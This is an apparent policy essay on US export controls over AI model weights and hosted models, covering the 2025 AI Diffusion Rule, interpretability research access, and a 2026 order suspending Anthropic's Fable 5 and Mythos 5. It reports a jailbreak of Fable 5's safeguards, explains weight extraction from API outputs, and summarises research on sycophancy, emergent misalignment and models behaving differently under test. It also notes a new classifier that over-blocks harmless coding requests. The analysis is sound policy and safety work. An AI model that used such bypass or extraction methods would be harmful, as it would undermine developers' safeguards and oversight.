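In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mostly about advanced chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models. Interpretability researchers had a stake in this because they study weights and the activations that a model computes with them. BIS never enforced the rule and has since deleted it, but it is still the fullest example of how a general control on weights might work.

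### What 4E091 covered

Classification 4E091 covered a model's "parameters", meaning any value the model learned during training, if the developer had used at least 10^26 mathematical operations to train it. Under BIS's counting method, training a simple network with N parameters on D pieces of data (for a language model, words or word fragments called tokens) takes about 6ND operations, because each piece takes about 2N operations to run through the network and another 4N to work backwards and adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

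BIS used computation as a proxy for ability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It partly acknowledged the proxy's weakness when it said that algorithmic advances had let closed-model developers build more capable models with the same computation. A developer with good enough methods could have built a frontier model below the threshold, and 4E091 would not have covered its weights.

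The control did not cover weights that anyone could download, or models derived from published weights, unless the additional training for a derived model took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gave a limit of 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text binds exporters.) No university team was likely to reach that limit. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, roughly one six-millionth of 2.5 × 10^25.

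BIS also exempted closed models no more advanced than the best open-weight model, again judging by training operations. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal closed weights if they could download something as good. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

One technical note might have unintentionally covered interpretability tools. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single closed model, the exporter also had to count the operations used to train the closed model. BIS presumably had distillation in mind. But interpretability researchers often train small networks called sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into recognizable features, and activations are arguably data that the model generates. On a literal reading, the count for a small autoencoder trained on a controlled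 model's activations could have included the model's 10^26 operations, and the autoencoder could then have required a license until the researchers published it.

### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every country, including allies. It also covered closed weights that foreign developers had trained abroad using chips or servers subject to the EAR.

A new License Exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), relaxed this for organizations headquartered in the United States or 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These organizations could receive controlled weights without applying for a license, except in Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China. BIS would presume refusal for organizations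 headquartered anywhere else. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list, so a university in Zurich would have needed a license that it was unlikely to get.

Even a university in a listed country would have struggled to use the exception. It had to keep the weights in a facility that met security standards BIS had written for large data centers. An accredited assessor had to certify every year that the facility complied with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest set of requirements for unclassified cloud services. The server room could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be on devices that no other organization used. The facility also had to vet anyone with unescorted access and turn away people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.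 BIS delayed these security conditions until January 2026, but a typical computer science department would not have been able to meet them by then.

BIS imposed no new restrictions on people who used a hosted model through an application or an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. A foreign researcher could have kept red-teaming a controlled model from an ordinary account.

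The binding text waived the license requirement for deemed exports (releases to foreigners inside the United States) to "permanent regular employees" of organizations headquartered in the United States or another listed country. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American developer could therefore have kept working with the weights. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, said that officials generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because they worried about the effect on American business.

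In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the exemption covered anyone such an organization employed, but the rule's text was narrower. The text relied on a definition in the bureau's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, which requires a person to have a job that lasts at least a year, or to be a long-term contractor who works full time and exclusively for the organization, under its direction, and has signed a nondisclosure certification. A summer intern would not qualify, and a doctoral student might, depending on how the university paid them.

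### The case for guarding weights

The developer of a hosted model can close a user's account, filter the answers or repair a flaw, but cannot do any of this to a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that access to the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, and warned that a terrorist organization that obtained them could permanently use all of the model's capabilities. The bureau was concerned that models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

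Weights are also unusually easy to spread. Smugglers have to move chips physically, but a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. BIS saw little hope of containing weights once they had leaked. However, an adversary who failed to steal them could not easily train their own without thousands of advanced chips.

This argument applies even if the researchers are trustworthy. BIS thought that every export increased the risk of theft, even when the recipient was a vetted organization in an allied country. An honest university laboratory with ordinary security could be the easiest place to steal a model from, which is a real drawback of giving outsiders the weights, however useful their findings.

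BIS gave safety research as one of its reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It wrote that small independent groups used them to study safety, trustworthiness and defenses against cyberattacks, and that wide availability let governments and researchers assess the models' risks. It judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the dangers "for now". At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

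That judgment was always provisional. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that open-weight models were rapidly catching up with closed ones, that users could get around their safeguards through fine-tuning or jailbreaking, and that nobody could recall them after release. If an open-weight model gives useful help with a biological weapon, its value to interpretability researchers will be a weak reason for having released it.

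### Eighteen months on the books

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a Federal Register notice and a replacement rule.

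The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put a planned rule called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on its agenda, but the formal rescission came only with the November 2026 chip rule. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so 4E091 remained in the regulations for about 18 months while BIS declined to apply it.

This explains why well-informed people described the rule's status differently. In June 2026, the Harvard Law Review wrote that BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025, while McGuire told Schneider that the administration was "not enforcing" its controls on models. McGuire's description was more accurate at the time.

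No exporter had to apply for a license under 4E091 before BIS promised not to enforce it, so the rule produced no documented case of a project that stopped or a researcher who lost access. A cautious developer might have declined to share weights in early 2025 because it expected the rule to apply, or later because BIS could withdraw its promise, but this would have been hard to notice. BIS observed that developers kept the most advanced closed weights to themselves, so the rule had little outside access to restrict.

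### What researchers do with activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through dozens of layers, each of which changes it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations vary with the input.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used activations to study character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They gave a model pairs of opposite instructions, one encouraging sycophancy and one discouraging it, and asked it the same questions under both. Another AI model graded the answers, so that the researchers could discard any that had not followed the instructions. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens in each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

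v = average activation in sycophantic answers − average activation in the other answers

The result, v, is a "persona vector", a direction in the model's activations that goes with the trait. To find out whether it also influences the trait, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model was writing an answer:

new activation = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the change. Adding the vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made it less so. The researchers could also measure how far an activation pointed along v before the model wrote anything, which helped predict how the model would behave.

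The researchers then looked at fine-tuning, which can change a model's character in unintended ways. When it did, the model's activations had usually shifted along the corresponding vector. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the problem but could make the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better, because the training data no longer had to push the model in the unwanted direction.

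A tester with a hosted account could write the same prompts, grade the answers and learn how often a model flatters its users. But they could not calculate v from the text of the answers or add it to the model's activations. Without that intervention, they could not tell whether a pattern inside the model helps produce flattery or merely accompanies it. Adding the vector during fine-tuning also requires control over training, which usually means having the weights.

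The distinction matters for safety because a model that gives acceptable answers may have lost an unwanted tendency, or may suppress it in situations that look like tests. Further prompts can provide evidence about which is true, but a researcher who can see and change the activations can check more directly. Interpretability methods can also be wrong. A direction that seems to represent sycophancy might represent something broader, such as agreeableness, so researchers still need to test their explanations against behavior.

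### The models outsiders study

Chen, Arditi and colleagues ran these experiments on two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba in China and one from Meta in the United States. One of the colleagues, Jack Lindsey, worked at Anthropic, which had much stronger models of its own, but the open models let other researchers repeat the work.

Research on "emergent misalignment" shows more clearly what outsiders gain from having the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service, and in an open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen series.

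Outsiders could show that GPT-4o had the problem but could not look inside the model for its cause. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and found a direction in the activations of one misaligned version that they could use to suppress bad behavior in other versions, including some fine-tuned on different data. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism within that model. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to the model's internals, could have determined whether GPT-4o went wrong in the same way.

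Chinese developers have also released large models that outside researchers can study. In 2025 the American company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters. Smaller Qwen models are popular because they come in many sizes, which lets a researcher develop a method on a small model and then test it on a larger one.

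American open-weight models remain useful alternatives. Anthropic researchers developed circuit tracing, a method that follows how features inside a model influence one another and the model's answer. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. In 2025, Anthropic supported an open-source version that outsiders could use on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. These cases show that outside interpretability research depends heavily on open weights and that Chinese models support some of its important results. There are too few cases to estimate what share of the field would stop without Chinese models.

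The size of the gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the measure. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance of the best open-weight models about 15% below that of closed systems. McGuire, speaking to Schneider in June 2026, assumed a lag of about a year and guessed that an open-weight model might match Anthropic's Mythos in around eight months. Interpretability researchers are often further behind than either figure suggests, because they tend to study models small enough to run on a few chips. A persona vector from a model with 7 billion parameters is weak evidence of whether a frontier model hides its intentions during a test.

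### Remote tools

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University in Boston, helps with the cost of studying larger models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service. A researcher writes code that selects part of a model and specifies what to record or change there. The NNsight software sends these instructions to a server that already holds the model, and the server sends back the requested results. Someone with a laptop can then experiment on a model that would normally need a rack of expensive chips.

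NDIF was built around open-weight models, so it helps researchers who lack hardware but doesn't give them access to closed models. A developer could offer a similar service for its own closed model, letting outsiders submit experiments while the weights stay on its servers.

The developer would have to be careful about what the service returned. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. A user who can see both x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, 8,192 independent pairs are enough, and a few dozen pages of text might supply them. In a related attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only what OpenAI's API returned about the models'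 outputs.

BIS addressed this kind of leak in the security conditions of the 2025 rule, which required a facility holding controlled weights to limit how much information could flow out through each interface. If the flow was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the facility could offer access only through "a narrow, well-defined API" that it had reviewed for security.

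The limit works out to about 127 kilobytes a second for a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. A single activation with 16,384 numbers takes up about 33 kilobytes at the same precision, so a tool that returned four every second would exceed the limit. This condition applied to facilities that relied on AIA or on BIS's special authorization for data centers. A developer that ran the tool from its own servers in the United States would not have had to meet it, though it would have had the same reasons for caution.

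A well-designed tool could still support a good deal of research. To calculate a persona vector, the server can average thousands of activations and return only the averages. To test the vector, it can add it to the model's activations and return the model's answers. Researchers who want to trace every step of a calculation need much more detail. They also need to trust that the developer is running the experiment on the model it claims to be using. Someone who holds the weights can check this and repeat the experiment years later.

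### A worked example

Suppose a team at an American university wants to compare sycophancy in an open-weight model and in a closed American model that falls under 4E091. One member is a doctoral student from China on a student visa, and another is a permanent lecturer at a university in London. To isolate the effect of the law, assume the closed model's developer is willing to give them access.

The table compares the 2025 rule with a stricter version that drops the exemption for employees, and with a separate license requirement for publishing the weights of models above some level of ability.

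| Kind of access | 2025 rule as written | 2025 rule without the employee exemption | License needed to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Whole team can use it | Whole team can use it | Team keeps the models it has, but new ones may never appear |
| Closed weights at the developer's US office | Lecturer can take part; student can if the university employs them for at least a year | Student needs a license and would probably not get one; lecturer may need one too | No direct change |
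| Remote tool that returns activations | Probably no license for anyone, if the results do not reveal the weights | Probably the same | No direct change for a closed model |

The 2025 rule would have made no difference for an open-weight model. A student could have downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them and sent the new version to London. Methods were not controlled either, because BIS excludes from the EAR information that an instructor releases in a university catalog course.

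The student's contract matters for the closed weights. The exemption covered permanent regular employees of any organization headquartered in a listed country, and the text did not require that organization to be the developer. A student with a research job that lasted a year or more could therefore have worked with the weights at the developer's office. A student on a scholarship, or with a new contract every semester, might have needed a license for the same work. BIS would probably have refused the license, because a release to a Chinese citizen counts as an export to China.

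The lecturer could have visited the developer under the same exemption. But the developer would have needed a license to send a copy of the weights to London unless the university there could use AIA, which required a facility that met the data-center standards. BIS indicated that it would usually approve a license for Britain, though the team would still have had to wait for the decision.

Dropping the employee exemption would make access depend on nationality. The team could exclude the student from the closed-model work or drop the closed model from the study. A developer that turned away every foreign visitor to avoid checking their documents would exclude the lecturer too. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further and excluded the company's own foreign staff.

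The remote tool looks safest in all three cases. Activations are not values that the model learned during training, so they fell outside the definition of "parameters" in 4E091, and BIS had said it was adding no restrictions on APIs. But if the tool returned enough detail for someone to reconstruct the weights, the developer could hardly claim it had not released them. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer could reduce that risk for the whole team by having the tool return averages, without checking anyone's nationality.

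### Controlling weights that are already public

A license requirement for publishing weights would harm this team's work most, because open-weight models are the ones the team can normally use. The requirement would have to take effect before the developer published anything. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued in September that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints".

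The AI Diffusion Rule suggests where those might be. BIS restricted the chips used for training and the transfer of weights that were still secret. It also warned cloud companies to look closely at customers with foreign parent companies who wanted to train a model above the threshold. Such controls can slow the development of powerful new models without interfering with research on earlier ones, but they do nothing about a dangerous model that is already on thousands of computers.

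To stop such a model from becoming public, a government would have to act at the moment of publication. McGuire told Schneider that if he took the administration's reasons for the June order at face value, he could not see how it could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. His position is consistent, because if a way around a hosted model's safeguards is dangerous enough to justify an emergency order, a copy whose safeguards anyone can remove is more dangerous. A narrow control on the most capable models would deprive researchers of the open-weight models they most want to study, but the security argument would also be strongest for those models.

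A broad control would be much harder to defend. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify users' identities, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Another in the same publication points out that most universities will never be able to build a frontier model and will keep using open ones. It also predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would drive users toward Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress.

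Interpretability research would then depend even more on developers whom BIS has little practical power to license. In the 2025 rule, BIS claimed authority over some foreign weights because the chips used to produce them contained American technology. Chinese developers could have ignored that claim and posted their weights online, and the rule itself exempted published weights.

The US government might also restrict the use of Chinese models directly. Tech Policy Press reports that administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The article calls a ban a terrible idea, although it argues that developers of open models should meet the same kinds of risk-reduction requirements as other developers. Export law would be an awkward way to impose a ban, since an American who downloads Qwen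 is importing technology. If the government imposed a ban under another law, the imaginary team would have to repeat its open-weight experiments on Llama or Gemma, and a real team that had spent two years building tools for Qwen would have to decide whether it could start again.

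## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In January 2025, BIS chose to control the weights of the most powerful closed models but not their hosted use. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, hosted models whose weights customers had never received.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, whose members use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

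Two days later, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the company had shut off both models for every customer.

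Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Lutnick partly relented on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
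| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | The approved US organizations, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for other partners |

The controls lasted 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable 5's return to June 30, but Anthropic restored access on July 1.

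### Why Americans lost access too

Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter. Its main sentence, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a license before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so on its face the letter let Anthropic continue serving them in the United States.

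The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies also build models into their own software through an API. An American company's account may therefore pass on requests from staff or customers of any nationality, and Anthropic would see only the company.

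Americans lost access too, though the letter did not require it. It would be unfair to blame excessive caution, because the letter gave Anthropic no time to build a nationality check, and serving even one foreign user by mistake could have led to a civil penalty. The administration had also spent part of that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model altogether, and the license requirement brought that about.

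The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality, it could obey a similar order in the future by cutting off only foreigners. American researchers would keep their access, but the government would face fewer complaints at home and might feel less pressure to lift the order quickly.

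The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, unlike the 2025 rule, had no exemption for permanent employees. Axios reported that the effects were immediate inside Anthropic, where many foreign-born workers need the models for their jobs. "Foreign-born" is broader than the legal category, since naturalized citizens and permanent residents could keep working. Anthropic has not disclosed how many employees it locked out or which teams they were on.

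### The administration's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's side on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the control. Sacks wanted it lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

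Other officials described the order as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). One also said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a reasonable argument for a short control. If a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, a few weeks' delay gives defenders a head start, and a developer can recall a hosted model, unlike published weights. The concern about government systems also had some basis. HSF Kramer cites a Reuters report from later that month that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems.

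Officials were already uneasy about who had access. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model to 12 Glasswing partners in April and then to about 40 more American companies. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved a further 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

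Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* also complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A spokesperson said the White House had not raised the suspected Chinese access when discussing the bypass.

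The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with the company for hours early on Friday. Anthropic's source described a call in the early afternoon with a deadline and no explanation. A source close to the company added that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and met no objection. Neither side has published a record of the calls. Both agree that the government asked for the models to be taken down and that Anthropic had not done so when the letter came.

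Some observers suspected that the order was revenge. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. Rasser makes a criticism that doesn't depend on motive, arguing that the procedure was inadequate even if the technical case was sound, because no trusted body had checked Amazon's claim before the government acted on it.

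### The provisions in the letter

When Anthropic announced the order, outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security assumed that Commerce was using its power to send "is informed" letters about weapons of mass destruction. It said such letters had been used before but called this one's breadth unprecedented.

The published letter relied on a different provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that this section lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or serve a military-intelligence purpose. The letter set no end date and also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 export-control act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

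The first provision, section 744.22, fits the order badly. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, it concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The government's best defense of the order is probably the risk of diversion. A user in Seoul or London could pass the model's answers to Chinese intelligence or be a front for it. The suspicion about the South Korean company suggests that officials had this in mind, and Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks". This risk could justify a license requirement outside the listed countries, but it is a much weaker reason for including the British government's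 testing institute or an Anthropic employee from Canada.

Four members of the House, two from each party, put some of these questions to Lutnick on June 18 in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the tests behind it, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

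The members of Congress also asked whether other developers had received similar letters. An anonymous official had told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' existing models as national-security threats, but that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. This was the closest thing developers and outside testers had to a published threshold.

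### Weights, answers and access

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, dangerous information in its answers, and any use of the model.

Weights fit export law most easily, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Even among employees, the theory covers only those who open the files that hold the weights. Employees who only prompt an internal version of Claude see no more of the model than a customer does, but the letter did not distinguish between the two groups.

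Anthropic also sells access to its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them runs a copy on a server in another country, somebody has to send the weights there, which is an export in the ordinary sense. That would justify requiring a license for the copy, but it would not make a prompt sent from Toronto to a server in Virginia an export.

The theory that the models' answers are controlled technology starts from the EAR's definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, its explanation might count. Harvard Law Review objects that the order named the models but not any particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. The order also covered answers the models had not yet written, although BIS has said that potential access to technology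 is not a release.

Existing law also treats this kind of information more leniently than the order did. The ACE exception lets people share technology for intrusion software with private recipients in most countries. That policy is hard to reconcile with banning the whole model worldwide to keep similar information out of some of its answers. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

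The remaining possibility is that using the model counts as a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it unprecedented to extend export controls both to AI models and to the provision of access to them. Against treating use as a release, Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because a release has to reveal something about the technology. If the government relied instead on the risk of distillation, it would have to explain why a few questions from a foreign student were a release when only a systematic campaign could copy the model's abilities.

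In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The government could reply that the House only wanted to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber cannot settle what an older statute means. The bill was not yet law when he wrote in June. Even under the bill, BIS would need grounds to control a particular model before it could require a license for remote use.

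Harvard Law Review also considers whether the government could have used economic sanctions instead. The government's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions forbids restrictions on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. A separate executive order on foreign threats to American technology was designed mainly for imports.

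Rozenshtein found the order's legal framework "facially plausible", but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". They differed partly because Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and assumed a general use of the EAR. The order relied on military intelligence, which made it harder to defend. Rozenshtein also had doubts about the main question, whether use of a hosted model is an export.

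### The Legion lawsuit and the rules since

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

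Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the emergency-powers law. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential argument because the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

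No court ruled on the order. Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not join Legion's lawsuit. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (July 31, 2026), a notice of a Law360 article from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane. Karn's challenge to the encryption rules ended in much the same way, though he waited almost six years and Legion waited about a week. Because the reversal came so quickly, there is no judgment against Commerce, and it could send another such letter.

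BIS also left the question open in its November 2026 rule. The new license requirement that Morrison Foerster describes applies to chips in data centers, so a Chinese developer may lose access to a large cluster it rents to train a model. But the rule does not require a license for a foreigner to send prompts to an American model.

The government can also restrict a model without a letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. HSF Kramer says the administration had asked for the staggered release. Outside evaluators who were not on the list had no access to GPT-5.6 either, and there was no order they could challenge.

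### The testing that stopped

Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived, so an academic with an ordinary account could have lost at most a study they had just begun and access for the next 18 days. People who had worked on the model before its release had more to lose. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, and several private organizations it does not name spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

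The Next Web reports that UK AISI was still evaluating the models when it lost access, but it gives no source and does not say which tests stopped. The claim is plausible because the letter had no exception for allied governments. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access and was reportedly told there was "zero chance".

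No named researcher at UK AISI, a private testing organization or a university has published an account of a particular evaluation of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that the order interrupted. Miller and Junger described under oath what the encryption rules had stopped them from doing. The closest equivalent in 2026 is Legion's complaint, which concerns commercial software. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the silence. Most testers may also have switched to other models for a few weeks and thought the delay too small to write about.

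Interpretability research outside Anthropic probably lost very little directly. Customers had no access to either model's weights or activations before June 12, and the order did not cover open-weight models. The work of foreign interpretability researchers inside Anthropic, however, can require the weights, and the legal argument for a restriction was strongest for them. None of them has publicly described a stopped project.

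The effect on security defenders is also less clear than early commentary suggested. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* says many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Mythos 5 was three days old, so they must have been relying mainly on the April version. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, which suggests these defenders lost the newest version and kept the older one. But the main sentence of Lutnick's letter refers loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", and no Glasswing partner has said publicly which version it could still use.

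In an open letter, over 80 people who work in cybersecurity, some of them leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The letter shows that defenders objected widely, but not how many vulnerabilities went unfixed.

### The conditions for return

Lutnick restored access for American organizations first. His June 26 letter removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for the institutions on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model, but a French bank could not. Access now depended less on a person's nationality than on whether the government had approved their employer.

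The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four more days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5, which had more safeguards. If Anthropic followed the wording strictly, its foreign safety staff could work with the underlying model again but could not test the repaired safeguards in the version the public would use. The company has not said how it handled this.

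To address the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic finished the fix in under three weeks, so the lockout of foreign staff did not prevent it, though it may have slowed it. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers those instead. A security researcher who regained access to Fable 5 on July 1 may therefore have found it less useful for defensive work than it had been on June 11.

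Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, which it described as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It would give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell the government quickly about serious bypasses of its safeguards, set aside computing power for government testing, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Outside researchers gained a program for reporting possible cyber-related bypasses of Fable 5, but the commitments did not include access for them before release or protect their existing access from another order.

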